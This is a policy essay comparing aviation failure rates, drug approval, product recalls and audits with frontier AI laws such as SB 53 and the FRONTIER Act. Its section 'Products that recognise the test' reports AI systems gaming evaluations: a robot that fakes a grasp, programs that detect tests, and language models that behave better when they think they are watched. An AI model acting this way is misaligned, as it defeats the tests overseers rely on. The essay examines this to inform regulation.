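### Failure rates for aircraft and benefits for medicines

Aviation regulators use a numerical failure rate. The long-standing text of the American regulation, reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires any failure that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" to be "extremely improbable". Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) puts this at about one in a billion (10^-9) per flight hour.

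Regulators derived the number from accident records. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, an article in a helicopter trade magazine, starts with the roughly four accidents per million flight hours of the 1970s. If a tenth of them involved aircraft systems, those systems caused about four accidents per ten million hours. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do better, so they set a limit of one per ten million (10^-7). They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible failures that could destroy it and gave each an equal share:

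10^-7 ÷ 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour

The figure of 100 was a convenient guess, but the calculation began with a count of real crashes.

Nobody can test for this rate directly, because a billion flight hours is about 114,000 years. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1* (1982) said that aircraft had become so complex that engineers could not always judge the effects of a failure from tests and historical data, and it offered methods of analysis. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10^-5 × 10^-5 = 10^-10, which meets the target.

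The calculation is wrong if one fault can disable both systems, or if the manufacturer misjudges how serious a failure would be. Boeing assumed that pilots of its 737 MAX would quickly counter any faulty activation of a new flight-control program, so it did not class that failure as catastrophic. The program relied on a single sensor, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Under a 2024 rule, FAA's *System Safety Assessments*, a catastrophic failure must be extremely improbable and must not result from any single fault. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2022), a draft of the agency's guidance, describes its methods as an acceptable but not the only way to show compliance, and says they supplement engineering judgement.

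The FDA instead compares a drug's benefits with its risks for a stated use, so it can accept severe side effects in a cancer drug that it would not accept in a headache pill. It approved thalidomide in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy, and in 2006 for a bone marrow cancer, under strict controls to prevent use in pregnancy. As AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) points out, monitoring continues after approval because nobody can anticipate every effect. The patient who takes the risk usually also gets the benefit, which makes the two easier to compare.

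### Intended use and foreseeable misuse

Most product standards are based on a hazard analysis. Engineers consider the product's intended use and the mistakes people predictably make with it, work out what could go wrong, and estimate how likely and how serious the harm would be. They then change the design, add a guard or, if neither is practical, write a warning. The maker of a stepladder has to allow for people who stand on the top step, but probably not for people who use it as a bridge between two roofs.

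The CPSC (2019) gives examples in its regulation on product defects. Shoes marketed for long-distance running are defective if running long distances in them might injure a tendon. A power tool without adequate warnings is defective if foreseeable misuse could hurt someone, even if nobody has reported an injury.

The extent of a manufacturer's responsibility for misuse is less clear. In a 2017 case about small magnets, a majority of the commissioners thought that misuse alone could make a design defective. Buerkle (2017) rejected that reading of the regulation in *Opinion of Acting Chairman Buerkle Concurring in Part and Dissenting in Part*.

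The EU AI Act requires providers of what it calls high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to state each system's intended purpose and consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so frontier developers usually start instead with a harm, such as a terrorist making a pathogen, and ask whether the model could contribute to it. This works for harms that someone has thought of in advance, but it does not produce anything like a full list of uses.

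### Safety frameworks that developers write

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must follow the safety framework it publishes. The framework must describe the thresholds at which the developer would consider a model's abilities dangerous, how it tests whether a model has reached them and what it does if one has. SB 53 does not say where the thresholds should be, and no official can reject a framework for being too lax. A developer may weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

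The statutes are more precise about which harms count.

| Rule | Harm it addresses | Limit on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | "Critical harm": mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | No release if the risk of critical harm is "unreasonable" |
| RAISE Act, New York, as first passed in June 2025 | "Critical harm": death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage | No deployment if the risk of critical harm is "unreasonable" |
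| SB 53, California | "Catastrophic risk": death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | The developer sets its own thresholds |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill, as introduced) | "Catastrophic risk": 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | Minimum requirements for frameworks; for the largest developers, benefits must outweigh the risk |
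| EU AI Act | "Systemic risk": large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society, with no figures | Developers must assess and reduce the risk |

Under California's law and the federal bill, the harm must also result from one of the listed causes, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

The aviation rule specifies which failures count as catastrophic and how improbable they must be. SB 53 defines a catastrophe but doesn't set an acceptable probability of one. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act did set a limit, an "unreasonable" risk, using wording from product law. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 and New York amended the RAISE Act, so neither text is in force.

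Until harmonised standards exist, the EU is relying on a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show by other means that it meets the Act. For their most capable models, signatories must examine four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They then define measurable tiers of risk, explain which tiers they consider acceptable, and go ahead with a model only if its risk falls within those. So a European developer also proposes its own limit, but the Commission can question that limit and, since August 2026, has been able to use enforcement powers if it finds the developer's measures inadequate.

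The FRONTIER Act would give American officials a larger role. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks. An independent organisation would also assess whether the largest developers' precautions are enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

This test resembles the FDA's, but it could be very weak without a further limit. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at a little over $13 million, so 50 deaths would count as about $0.7 billion. A model that brought $50 billion in benefits a year would pass a simple comparison even if it caused a disaster of that size every year. The people who died might never have used the model, whereas a cancer patient normally chooses to take the drug. The regulator could solve this by capping the probability of a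 catastrophe, but the bill's summary does not mention a cap.

Product law also lets industry write many of its own standards, so developer-written frameworks are not new in that respect. But a voluntary standard for high chairs comes from a committee of competing manufacturers, consumer representatives and officials, and the CPSC can overrule it. SB 53 is looser than modern product law is even for ordinary household goods, because a frontier developer writes its framework alone and California cannot overrule it.

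The closest match is probably the US Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, which required medicines to have truthful ingredient labels but did not require them to be safe. SB 53 similarly requires a truthful account of a company's precautions. In 1937 a liquid antibiotic made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 Americans. Its maker had broken the law mainly by calling it an "elixir" when it contained no alcohol. The following year, Congress required evidence of safety before sale.

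*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments begin mostly with broad principles for frontier AI and move towards specific rules later. Specific rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and can encourage box-ticking. Schuett and colleagues also think that developers are currently better placed than regulators to invent safety practices. But because they assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, they want regulators and outside experts to watch closely how companies apply the principles. California has adopted this flexible first stage with much less supervision than the paper recommends.

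### Leicht's argument from generality

Anton Leicht argues in *AI Is Not A Product* that better standards would not solve the problem, because product regulators ask the wrong question about a general-purpose model. They can ask whether a self-driving car is safer than a human driver, but a frontier model affects education, crime, science and employment at once, and may improve some while making others worse.

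Leicht's argument has three steps:

1. The benefits and the harms come from the same abilities. A model that explains chemistry well to a schoolchild can also explain it to a criminal, so removing the harm damages the benefit.
2. The decision therefore has to be a trade-off between fields, and product law has no method for making one. A court that finds a company liable for an injury does not reduce the damages because the product helped other people.
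3. Without such a method, each interest group demands rules for the harm it knows about. Fraud specialists want to prevent scams and unions want to protect jobs, but the wider benefits have no natural lobby. Developers end up with overlapping restrictions, and Leicht sees the EU AI Act as an early case.

Kitchen knives are a problem for the second step. Under the CPSC's regulation on defects, a knife's sharpness is not a defect, although it can cause serious injury, because it makes the knife useful and that usefulness outweighs the risk. Leicht says product law cannot make this kind of trade-off. The regulation also describes a kite made of electrically conductive material, which makes it more beautiful but could electrocute someone if the kite touched a power line. The CPSC considers this kite defective. It would still fly if it were made of another material, whereas a blunt knife would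 be useless. For AI, this suggests asking how useful a model would remain if it refused dangerous requests. Developers already train models to refuse some requests, so a model's usefulness is at least partly separable from its danger. But a knife attack rarely kills more than a few people, so the CPSC has never had to decide whether a knife's usefulness justifies a risk of mass death.

Medicines give Leicht more support. The FDA approves a drug for particular uses, but American doctors may prescribe it for others, and roughly a fifth of prescriptions are for unapproved uses. So a product can be under control even if its regulator hasn't examined all its uses, in this case because a doctor decides who receives it. The system works less well when one group gets the benefit and another suffers the harm. Opioid painkillers helped many patients with severe pain, but some pills reached people who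 had no prescription and became addicted. In 2017 the US National Academies advised the FDA to give more weight to harm to people other than the patients taking a drug. The agency had a method for weighing benefits and risks, but it had defined the affected population too narrowly.

Industrial chemicals are the strongest counterexample. Under the EU's REACH regulation, a company can apply to keep using a listed hazardous substance even if it cannot adequately control the risk. The Commission may authorise the use if the social and economic benefits outweigh the danger to health and the environment and no suitable alternative exists. In doing so, it openly weighs harms in one field against benefits in another. But the procedure is slow and covers fewer than 100 listed substances. It also requires a separate application for each use, and a chatbot has too many uses for that to work.

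Leicht is therefore wrong that product law cannot make such trade-offs, but its methods do depend on a manageable list of uses, as he says. His criticism applies much better to the EU's rules for particular uses of AI than to SB 53, which addresses a few extreme harms and does not cover most fields. Leicht favours transparency rules and regulation of the companies that build models.

He also argues that if smartphones have damaged teenagers' mental health, no single product launch did it. The harm would have built up as more children had phones and more apps competed for their attention, so a safety check on each new phone would have missed it. SB 53 would also miss damage that builds up slowly across many models, because it counts only harm from a single incident.

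AEI's paper also starts from the generality of language models but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that traditional risk management does not suit these models, so governments should regulate specific applications instead. Regulators would then avoid the endless list of uses, because a medical regulator, for example, would look only at medical uses. But a terrorist's request for help with a pathogen does not belong to any licensed application, so the approach is weakest for the catastrophic harms that frontier laws address.

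### A failure rate for AI

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a numerical limit on failure rates for AI, similar to the one in aviation. They argue that no major AI framework, including the EU AI Act, defines acceptable risk in measurable terms. The criticism is fair, although the rules for toys and power tools do not set an overall failure rate either.

The proposal separates the political decision from the technical one. A public authority first chooses the highest acceptable probability of failure, δ, and the range of conditions in which the system must work, ε. The developer must then show that the system's failure rate is no higher than δ within that range. For example, an automatic braking system would have to recognise pedestrians despite glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise.

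The tester takes an image that the system classifies correctly, makes many slightly altered copies, and records how much confidence the system gives to the most likely wrong answer for each copy. If these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the tester can use it to estimate how often the system would choose a wrong answer. Repeating this for many images and averaging the results gives an overall failure rate with a margin of error. The tester does not need access to the system's internal workings.

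Levy and Perl want to use aviation's 10^-9 for the braking system, which their method would struggle to show. They suggest calculating the number of samples with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula for how far an average may be from the truth. For a margin of error t and 99 per cent confidence, the formula is:

n = ln(100) ÷ (2t²)

With t = 10^-9, n is about 2.3×10^18. A computer running a million tests a second would need more than 70,000 years to finish. The bell curve lets the tester estimate rare failures for each image from fewer copies, but the estimate depends on the curve being accurate at its far edge, where the tester has almost no data.

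The method's record on language models is also limited. When researchers added random typing errors to text, the confidence scores often did not follow a normal distribution, so the formal guarantee did not hold. The estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the true values, which is impressive for many purposes, but an error of that size is more than a million times larger than 10^-9.

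Levy and Perl describe the braking example as a proof of concept and have not certified a real system. They also exclude deliberate attacks and situations outside the chosen range. Frontier AI laws largely concern those cases, since a person seeking a weapon will keep rewording a request until the model answers. Accidental faults in aircraft involve no such deliberate search for a weakness. Their two-stage procedure could therefore suit narrow systems such as automatic brakes, but it does not yet offer a standard for frontier models. Its most useful idea for frontier law is that a public authority should choose the acceptable risk before the developer starts measuring it.

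### Rules written before and after accidents

Many detailed safety standards followed disasters. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Lindsey, 2026) traces how this happened with American steamboats. In April 1838 the boilers of the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, leaving about 150 people dead or missing. Within three months Congress passed a law requiring inspectors to check that boilers were safe, but it did not define "safe". Local judges appointed the inspectors, whose standards varied widely. In 1852 the *Henry Clay* caught fire on the Hudson with about 500 passengers and two lifeboats, and at least 70 people died.

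Congress passed a stricter law 33 days after that fire. The 1852 act listed permitted boiler materials, required a pressure test with water, and made pilots and engineers obtain licences. But enforcement remained local, and in 1865 the *Sultana*, overloaded and with a badly repaired boiler, exploded and killed about 1,700 people. In 1871 Congress created a national inspection service to enforce the standards consistently. By then, 33 years had passed since it had imposed an undefined duty, and thousands of people had died.

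Lindsey compares the 1838 act with SB 1047, which also left important details to be decided later. The comparison fits SB 53 at least as well, except that SB 53 lets the company decide what is safe, a decision the 1838 act gave to an inspector.

Rules written before anyone understands a technology can also be too strict. In 1865, the British Parliament limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles per hour, or two in towns, and required a person with a red flag to walk at least 60 yards ahead. Legislators were thinking of steam engines weighing 12 tons or more, but the law later applied to light motor cars too. In 1896, Parliament exempted those cars from the walking escort and raised the speed limit to 14 miles per hour. Critics have long blamed these laws for Britain losing its early lead in cars, though Lindsey does not try to prove this.

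Lindsey concludes that AI rules should be specific, adaptable and grounded in evidence. These aims conflict for a catastrophe that has not yet happened, because regulators have no accident record on which to base specific rules. Even several years without a catastrophe are weak evidence of safety. If the annual risk were constant, four such years would be consistent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a risk as high as 53 per cent a year (since 0.47^4 is about 0.05). Aviation regulators could count crashes over millions of flight hours, and most of those crashes were small enough for the industry to survive and learn from.

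Some regulators have set standards without waiting for a disaster. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted numerical safety goals for reactors. It relied largely on engineering models of how valves, pumps and operators fail, because there had been too few serious reactor accidents to estimate the risk from past cases. Engineers do not have comparable models of how a language model fails.

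Genetic engineering is a more useful precedent for AI, because its first rules were also written when people knew little about the risks. In 1975 scientists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on precautions for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. The US National Institutes of Health issued strict guidelines the next year, then relaxed them from 1978 as evidence accumulated that most of the work was safe. The red-flag laws lasted for three decades partly because nobody had to review them. SB 53 provides for a yearly review of which models and companies it covers, but not of whether the companies' own safety thresholds are strict enough.

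## How a maker proves compliance before release

A safety limit works only if someone checks that products meet it. Lawyers call the checking procedures "conformity assessment". These procedures differ in who judges the evidence, who has to prove compliance, and whether the maker can sell the product in the meantime.

### From the maker's own certificate to government approval

Some household goods sold in the US, such as hammers, fall under no specific CPSC rule and need no certificate. Where a rule exists, the maker of a general-use product certifies its own compliance and can sell without prior approval, so the government has to find any violations. Carmakers selling in the US also certify their own compliance, by attaching a label to each car declaring that it meets federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration does not approve cars before sale, but it buys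 some models from dealers and tests them.

A children's product must pass tests at an accepted outside laboratory before the maker can sell it. The maker chooses the laboratory and pays for the tests, and no official has to read the results before the product goes on sale.

In the EU, most makers of toys and electrical goods declare their own products compliant. Makers of riskier goods, such as lifts, respirators and many medical devices, need a certificate before they can sell them. The certificate comes from a notified body, usually a private company that a national government has designated to assess products. The maker chooses and pays the notified body. A French company, Poly Implant Prothèse, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid this from its notified body, whose inspectors gave notice of their visits. By 2010, when French authorities halted sales, several hundred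 thousand women had the company's implants. EU law now requires unannounced inspections of device makers.

For aircraft, a government agency decides whether the maker has complied. A manufacturer must show the FAA, through analysis, ground tests and flights, that its design meets every applicable standard. It then needs approval for its factory and an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft it builds. The FAA has too few staff to check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's own employees to do much of the checking on its behalf.

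Medicines face the most demanding procedure. The company has to prove that a drug is safe and effective, normally through three stages of human trials. The FDA can refuse a drug because the evidence is too weak, even if nobody has shown that it does harm. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials is approved.

Whether even this procedure applies depends on the product's legal category. In the Cognitive Revolution transcript, Ball describes a company that released a genetically engineered mouth bacterium without consulting the FDA because, he says, the statute treats it as a probiotic.

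### Thalidomide and the power of the default

Thalidomide, Tegmark's main example, shows how much the default matters. The FDA did not approve the drug in that period and counted only 17 American cases, while more victims were born in West Germany than in any other country.

The American applicant, the William S. Merrell Company, filed in September 1960. Under the law of 1938, a new drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. The FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly told the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. The company withdrew the application in March 1962, some months after the drug was taken off the German market. By then it had sent more than 2.5 million tablets to over a thousand American doctors for "investigational" use, which the law allowed with hardly any supervision. Some of the American victims' mothers had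 taken these samples.

In 1960 the US required a review before sale, but approval was automatic unless the FDA objected. A less stubborn reviewer could have let the drug through by doing nothing. Since Congress changed the rule in 1962, companies have had to wait for the FDA's approval.

### Where the AI rules fall

California, Illinois and the federal FRONTIER Act all rely on a transparency report that the developer publishes before or when it releases a new model. The federal bill, which LegiScan tracks, requires the report to include the model's intended uses, the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outsiders took part. A developer may not knowingly give a false impression on these points, but it can release the model without waiting for anyone to read the report.

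AI developers self-certify only in a weak sense. An American carmaker certifies its car against a public standard that it didn't write, whereas an AI developer reports how its model fared under the company's own framework.

Audits bring in an outside reviewer, but usually after release. National Law Review (2026) reports that large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, the same day their safety frameworks become compulsory. The auditor must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflict of interest. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

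Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would need a yearly audit of whether it had substantially kept to its own framework. A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the developer's framework and precautions are good enough, including for models the developer uses only internally. It would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months.

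The White House accord of 29 September 2026 also provides for outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI as signatories. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would instead have given developers a defence against some injury lawsuits if a state-designated private body had certified their model.

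A Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal comes closest of these proposals to pre-market approval. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Department of Energy would test every model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. The bill would ban them from releasing a model, including as open weights, without complying, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day.

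| Rule | Who checks | What they check | Can the developer release first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | No outsider required | – | Yes, if it publishes its report |
| SB 315, Illinois | Independent auditor, yearly from 2028 | Compliance with the law; internal controls | Yes, if it publishes its report |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), large developers | Independent auditor, yearly | Whether the company followed its own framework | Yes, if it publishes its report |
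| FRONTIER Act (bill), very large developers | Licensed verifier, at least every six months | Whether the precautions are adequate | Yes, if it publishes its report |
| White House accord | External auditor | Internal controls | Yes |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Department of Energy | Dangerous abilities and behaviour | Only if it complies with the testing programme |

Even the Senate bill requires less than the FDA, which does not let a company sell a drug merely because the company took part in trials. Biometric Update describes compulsory testing and formal risk reports under the bill but no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated fully could apparently release a model that had done badly. The department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system to Congress, possibly including licences.

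Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models also assess their own models and do not need a notified body's certificate. The Commission can examine the models afterwards.

### What an auditor can find out

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper with 48 authors, argues that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food. The comparison holds for cots and company accounts. It holds less clearly for general-use products in the US, which can go on sale with only the maker's certificate, though many shops insist on a mark from a private laboratory. Ball co-wrote the paper, so he opposes an FDA for AI but evidently not all outside checks, although authorship did not require agreement with every claim.

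Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a rigorous check, by a third party with access to confidential information, of a developer's safety claims and practices. The lowest of their four levels of assurance matches the best current practice, in which the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. An auditor at the highest level could rule out significant deception by the company. They recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers and say the top two are not yet feasible. Inspectors would have needed something like the top level to rule out deception by Poly Implant Prothèse.

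Outside testing by government institutes in Britain and the US has already found safety problems in AI models, which the developers then fixed before release. But a cot stays the same after it passes its test, whereas developers keep changing an AI model and the software around it, so a conclusion about the system can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want continuous monitoring as well as periodic audits.

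Verification has a familiar weakness when the company being checked pays the verifier. Under the FRONTIER Act the developer hires its own verifier, and few companies are large enough to need one, so losing a single client could hurt a verifier badly. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million in 2000 from Enron, whose accounts it approved. Enron collapsed the next year. Congress responded by creating a public board to inspect auditors, and Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI.

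The FRONTIER Act addresses the problem partly through licensing. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had passed turned out to lack adequate precautions, unless it had identified the fault and the developer had failed to act on its advice. This could be a strong incentive, but it depends on officials noticing the failure, ideally before it leads to a catastrophe.

Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill because licensed verifiers can update their methods while a statute stays the same. But different verifiers may apply different tests, as local steamboat inspectors did after 1838. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an industry critic's objection to the "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier draft of the bill.

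### Tegmark and Ball on what the FAA asks for

Tegmark accepted Ball's point that aircraft makers prove things about parts and procedures, but thought these details served to establish something simpler: how many hours a plane flies on average before something fails. A company can change its alloy or its supplier as long as it meets the required average. He said nuclear law works the same way, since a company must show before it starts building that a meltdown is expected less than once in 10,000 years. Ball replied that this was true only in principle, because official guidelines push companies towards particular designs.

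American aviation law leaves engineers free to choose how they meet the 10^-9 target, but it also regulates matters as specific as the strength of the seats. Tegmark's nuclear figure is a benchmark the regulator uses for damage to a reactor's core, and it does not appear in any statute.

Ball's more serious point was that both kinds of proof depend on knowledge that AI developers lack. Metallurgists know how cracks grow in a turbine blade, so facts about the alloy are evidence about the plane's safety. No comparable fact about a model's weights would show that the model will refuse to help a terrorist. As a compromise, Ball suggested that if Tegmark could turn his worries into a test with an acceptable threshold, and enough credible experts supported it, the companies would probably run it without a law. That may be right, but a company that runs a test voluntarily can also ignore the result.

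Tegmark thought a legal duty would produce the missing knowledge. Drug companies spend heavily on trials because the first to meet the standard makes large profits, but he estimated, without giving a source, that AI companies spend perhaps 1 per cent of their budgets on safety. He proposed sorting AI systems into four classes, with very light duties for translation software and heavy ones for tools that design DNA. He credited this scheme to drug law, but it is closer to the American rules for medical devices, which have three classes. Most devices in the lowest class, such as bandages, are exempt from FDA review, while pacemakers need full approval.

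### Products that recognise the test

Whether the maker, a laboratory or an agency judges the result, a test is useful only if the product behaves in much the same way afterwards. Korzekwa argues that developers cannot assume this of AI. One of his examples is a simulated robot trained with human feedback to grasp objects. It learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

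Another example involves digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate. The researcher Charles Ofria wanted to remove mutations that made them copy faster, so he measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted the fast ones. The organisms evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop copying during the test, then copied quickly again once they were back with the others.

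Korzekwa was writing about simple systems in early 2023, but there is similar evidence for current language models. Developers and outside testers have reported that frontier models sometimes write in their reasoning that a scenario looks like an evaluation, and that some models behave better when they think it is one. METR's account of the Hugging Face attack is consistent with this, since agents trying to find out how a scorer worked had presumably realised that someone was scoring them.

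A tester learns less from a good result when the model recognises the test, whatever the reason for the result. The model may not be hiding anything, since many test scenarios are artificial and a model trained on text about AI evaluations could easily recognise them.

Car regulators have dealt with the same problem. In the United States, carmakers certify their own compliance with safety standards, but they need a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency for a car's emissions. Volkswagen obtained those certificates for diesel cars whose software detected laboratory tests from the steering, the speed and other signs. The software ran the emissions controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars with measuring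 equipment on board, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015. The EU has since added emissions tests on public roads.

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect emissions tests, so investigators had code to read and people to prosecute. A language model can learn to distinguish tests from real use during training without anyone intending it, and investigators would find no line of code responsible. The equivalent of an on-road emissions test would be to monitor the model in ordinary use, which would catch frequent, minor misconduct but would be a poor way to discover that the model will help someone misuse a pathogen.

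The Boeing 737 MAX behaved the same in tests as in service, but the FAA certified it without an accurate picture of the aircraft. Boeing made the new flight-control program considerably more powerful during development, and important FAA officials did not learn of the change. In 2021 the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the program, although a jury later acquitted the only one who stood trial. Boeing employees had done much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, and Congress tightened the rules on such delegation in 2020.

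An AI regulator would start with a similar disadvantage, because developers know far more about their models than any official does. The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers access to unredacted records, staff and systems. That access would help if a company concealed a change, as Boeing did, but much less if a model could detect that it was being tested, because the company might not know this either.

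### How many tests would be enough

Even when a model behaves normally under test, rare failures are hard to rule out. Suppose that it passes n independent trials without a single failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that still fits the result, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

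Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If 3,000 patients take a new drug in trials and none suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. If a million people then take the drug, 1,000 could suffer liver failure. Similarly, a chatbot that refuses all of 10,000 dangerous requests in testing could still answer three in every 10,000.

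A developer would need about three billion trials without a failure to show a failure rate of 10^-9. Levy and Perl's formula gives a far larger number, 2.3×10^18 samples, because it does not account for how rare the failures are. Running three billion trials can be feasible for software. They would cost $30 million at one cent per short exchange, which a frontier developer could afford, but $30 billion at $10 per long agent task.

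The larger difficulty is the assumption that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three billion rewordings of a few thousand requests are not three billion independent trials. People who want a weapon do not choose their requests at random, and a model that detects tests may behave differently outside them. Aircraft engineers avoid needing billions of flights by combining the known failure rates of separate parts, but nobody knows how to divide a language model into such parts.

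### A prohibition until scientists agree

An approval system whose requirements nobody can meet has the same immediate effect as a ban. The Future of Life Institute's proposed ban on developing superintelligence would end only once there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support.

The statement's prohibition differs from pre-market approval in several ways. The FDA judges each application against a legal standard, and a company that is refused can go to court. No company could end the ban by proving that its own system was safe, because lifting it depends on the opinion of scientists in general, and the statement doesn't specify who would decide when they agree. The ban also covers development, whereas a drug company may make and study a compound long before it can sell it. Lifting the ban would also require public support, which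 the FDA does not consider when it reviews a new drug.

The statement's default prohibition has precedents, including for its condition of public consent, but they cover much narrower things. In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of their most dangerous waste, which it still has not done. From 1978 to 2021 Montana required voters to approve any new nuclear plant. Since 2015 Congress has used annual spending laws to stop the FDA from considering trials that would start a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo. However, a nuclear plant or an edited embryo is much easier to recognise than a superintelligence.

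Ball thought a ban would defeat its own purpose, because someone has to build at least large parts of superintelligence in a controlled setting to find out whether it is safe. If only one approved group could do that, he said, it would have a monopoly on the technology, which might also be dangerous. Drug law makes testing possible by allowing supervised trials before approval, but the one-sentence statement contains no such exception. So Tegmark's comparison with medicines fits the licensing regime he defended in the debate much better than it fits the statement.

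### The free-speech objection to licensing

An American licence for AI models, unlike one for medicines, would face the objection that it restricts speech. Code and text can count as speech, and American courts are deeply suspicious of laws that require official permission to speak. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that a licensing system could probably survive this objection. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, so their conclusion deserves some caution.

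The leading case concerns Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program as an academic project in the 1990s and needed a government licence to publish it abroad. A federal court held that his source code was speech because programmers read it to exchange ideas. An appeals court at first agreed but withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the rehearing, so the case left no binding precedent. Mark and Scher infer that courts would probably protect the algorithms that engineers write and discuss. They infer that courts would probably not protect a model's weights, which are billions or trillions of numbers that instruct a machine and that nobody reads as an argument. They think courts would probably also protect the text a model produces, treating it as the amplified speech of the person using the model.

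If a court treated a model licence as a licence to speak, the law would have to set clear standards, require prompt decisions, give applicants access to a judge and make the government justify each refusal. These safeguards come largely from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about a cinema owner who showed a film without submitting it to the state's censors, whose approval was then required before a film could be shown.

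Mark and Scher reply that safety tests target dangerous conduct, such as scheming or help with weapons, and do not censor opinions. If courts accept that a rule is neutral about content, it needs only a substantial connection to an important public interest, and the special safeguards no longer apply. If courts reject that argument, the government must show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think the government could show this for biological weapons. They rely on a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government bar a charity from teaching conflict resolution to two designated terrorist groups, without proof that either was planning an imminent attack. They concede that some courts may find the risk of losing control over an AI system too speculative.

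Conduct is hard to separate from speech when a system acts mostly by producing text. Mark and Scher acknowledge that training a model to behave well in one area can change what it says in others, so a mandatory safety test might alter lawful speech as a side effect. The terrorism case is also an imperfect comparison because the government had already identified the groups that would receive the help, while most of a model's users are harmless.

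They expect the greater obstacle to be administrative. Congress would have to pass a law creating the licensing power, and the usual federal rulemaking process may be too slow for AI.

The free-speech safeguards also conflict with the feature of drug law that Tegmark values most, which is that the company carries the burden of proof. A court that saw a model licence as a licence to speak would put that burden on the government. A statute could satisfy such a court by letting officials refuse a model only when they can show it is dangerous. Officials would then have to license a model whenever the evidence was inconclusive, as it usually is for frontier models.

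## What happens after release: incident reports, recalls and shutdown orders

### A treadmill recall, step by step

Checks before sale miss some hazards, so American law also makes companies report dangers they discover later. Under section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act, a company must tell the CPSC "immediately" if it has information suggesting that a product breaks a safety rule, has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The agency's regulations define "immediately" as within 24 hours, although a company that is unsure can normally investigate for up to ten working days. *AI-Relevant Regulation* quotes the agency's advice as "when in doubt, report". Importers and shops have the same duty, which applies even if no one has been hurt.

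Peloton, which makes exercise equipment, began receiving reports in December 2018 that its Tread+ treadmill had pulled people, pets or objects under the back of the machine. It told the CPSC only in March 2021, after a child had died. By then it had more than 150 such reports, 13 of them involving injuries.

Once the CPSC has a report, its staff assess how many units the company has sold, how often the defect appears and how badly it could hurt someone. They then usually negotiate a recall, because forcing one on an unwilling company requires an administrative hearing that can take years. In the magnet case that divided the commissioners in 2017, for example, the staff had filed their complaint in 2012. If a hazard is imminent, the agency can ask a federal court for an order, but it cannot itself order a company to stop sales immediately.

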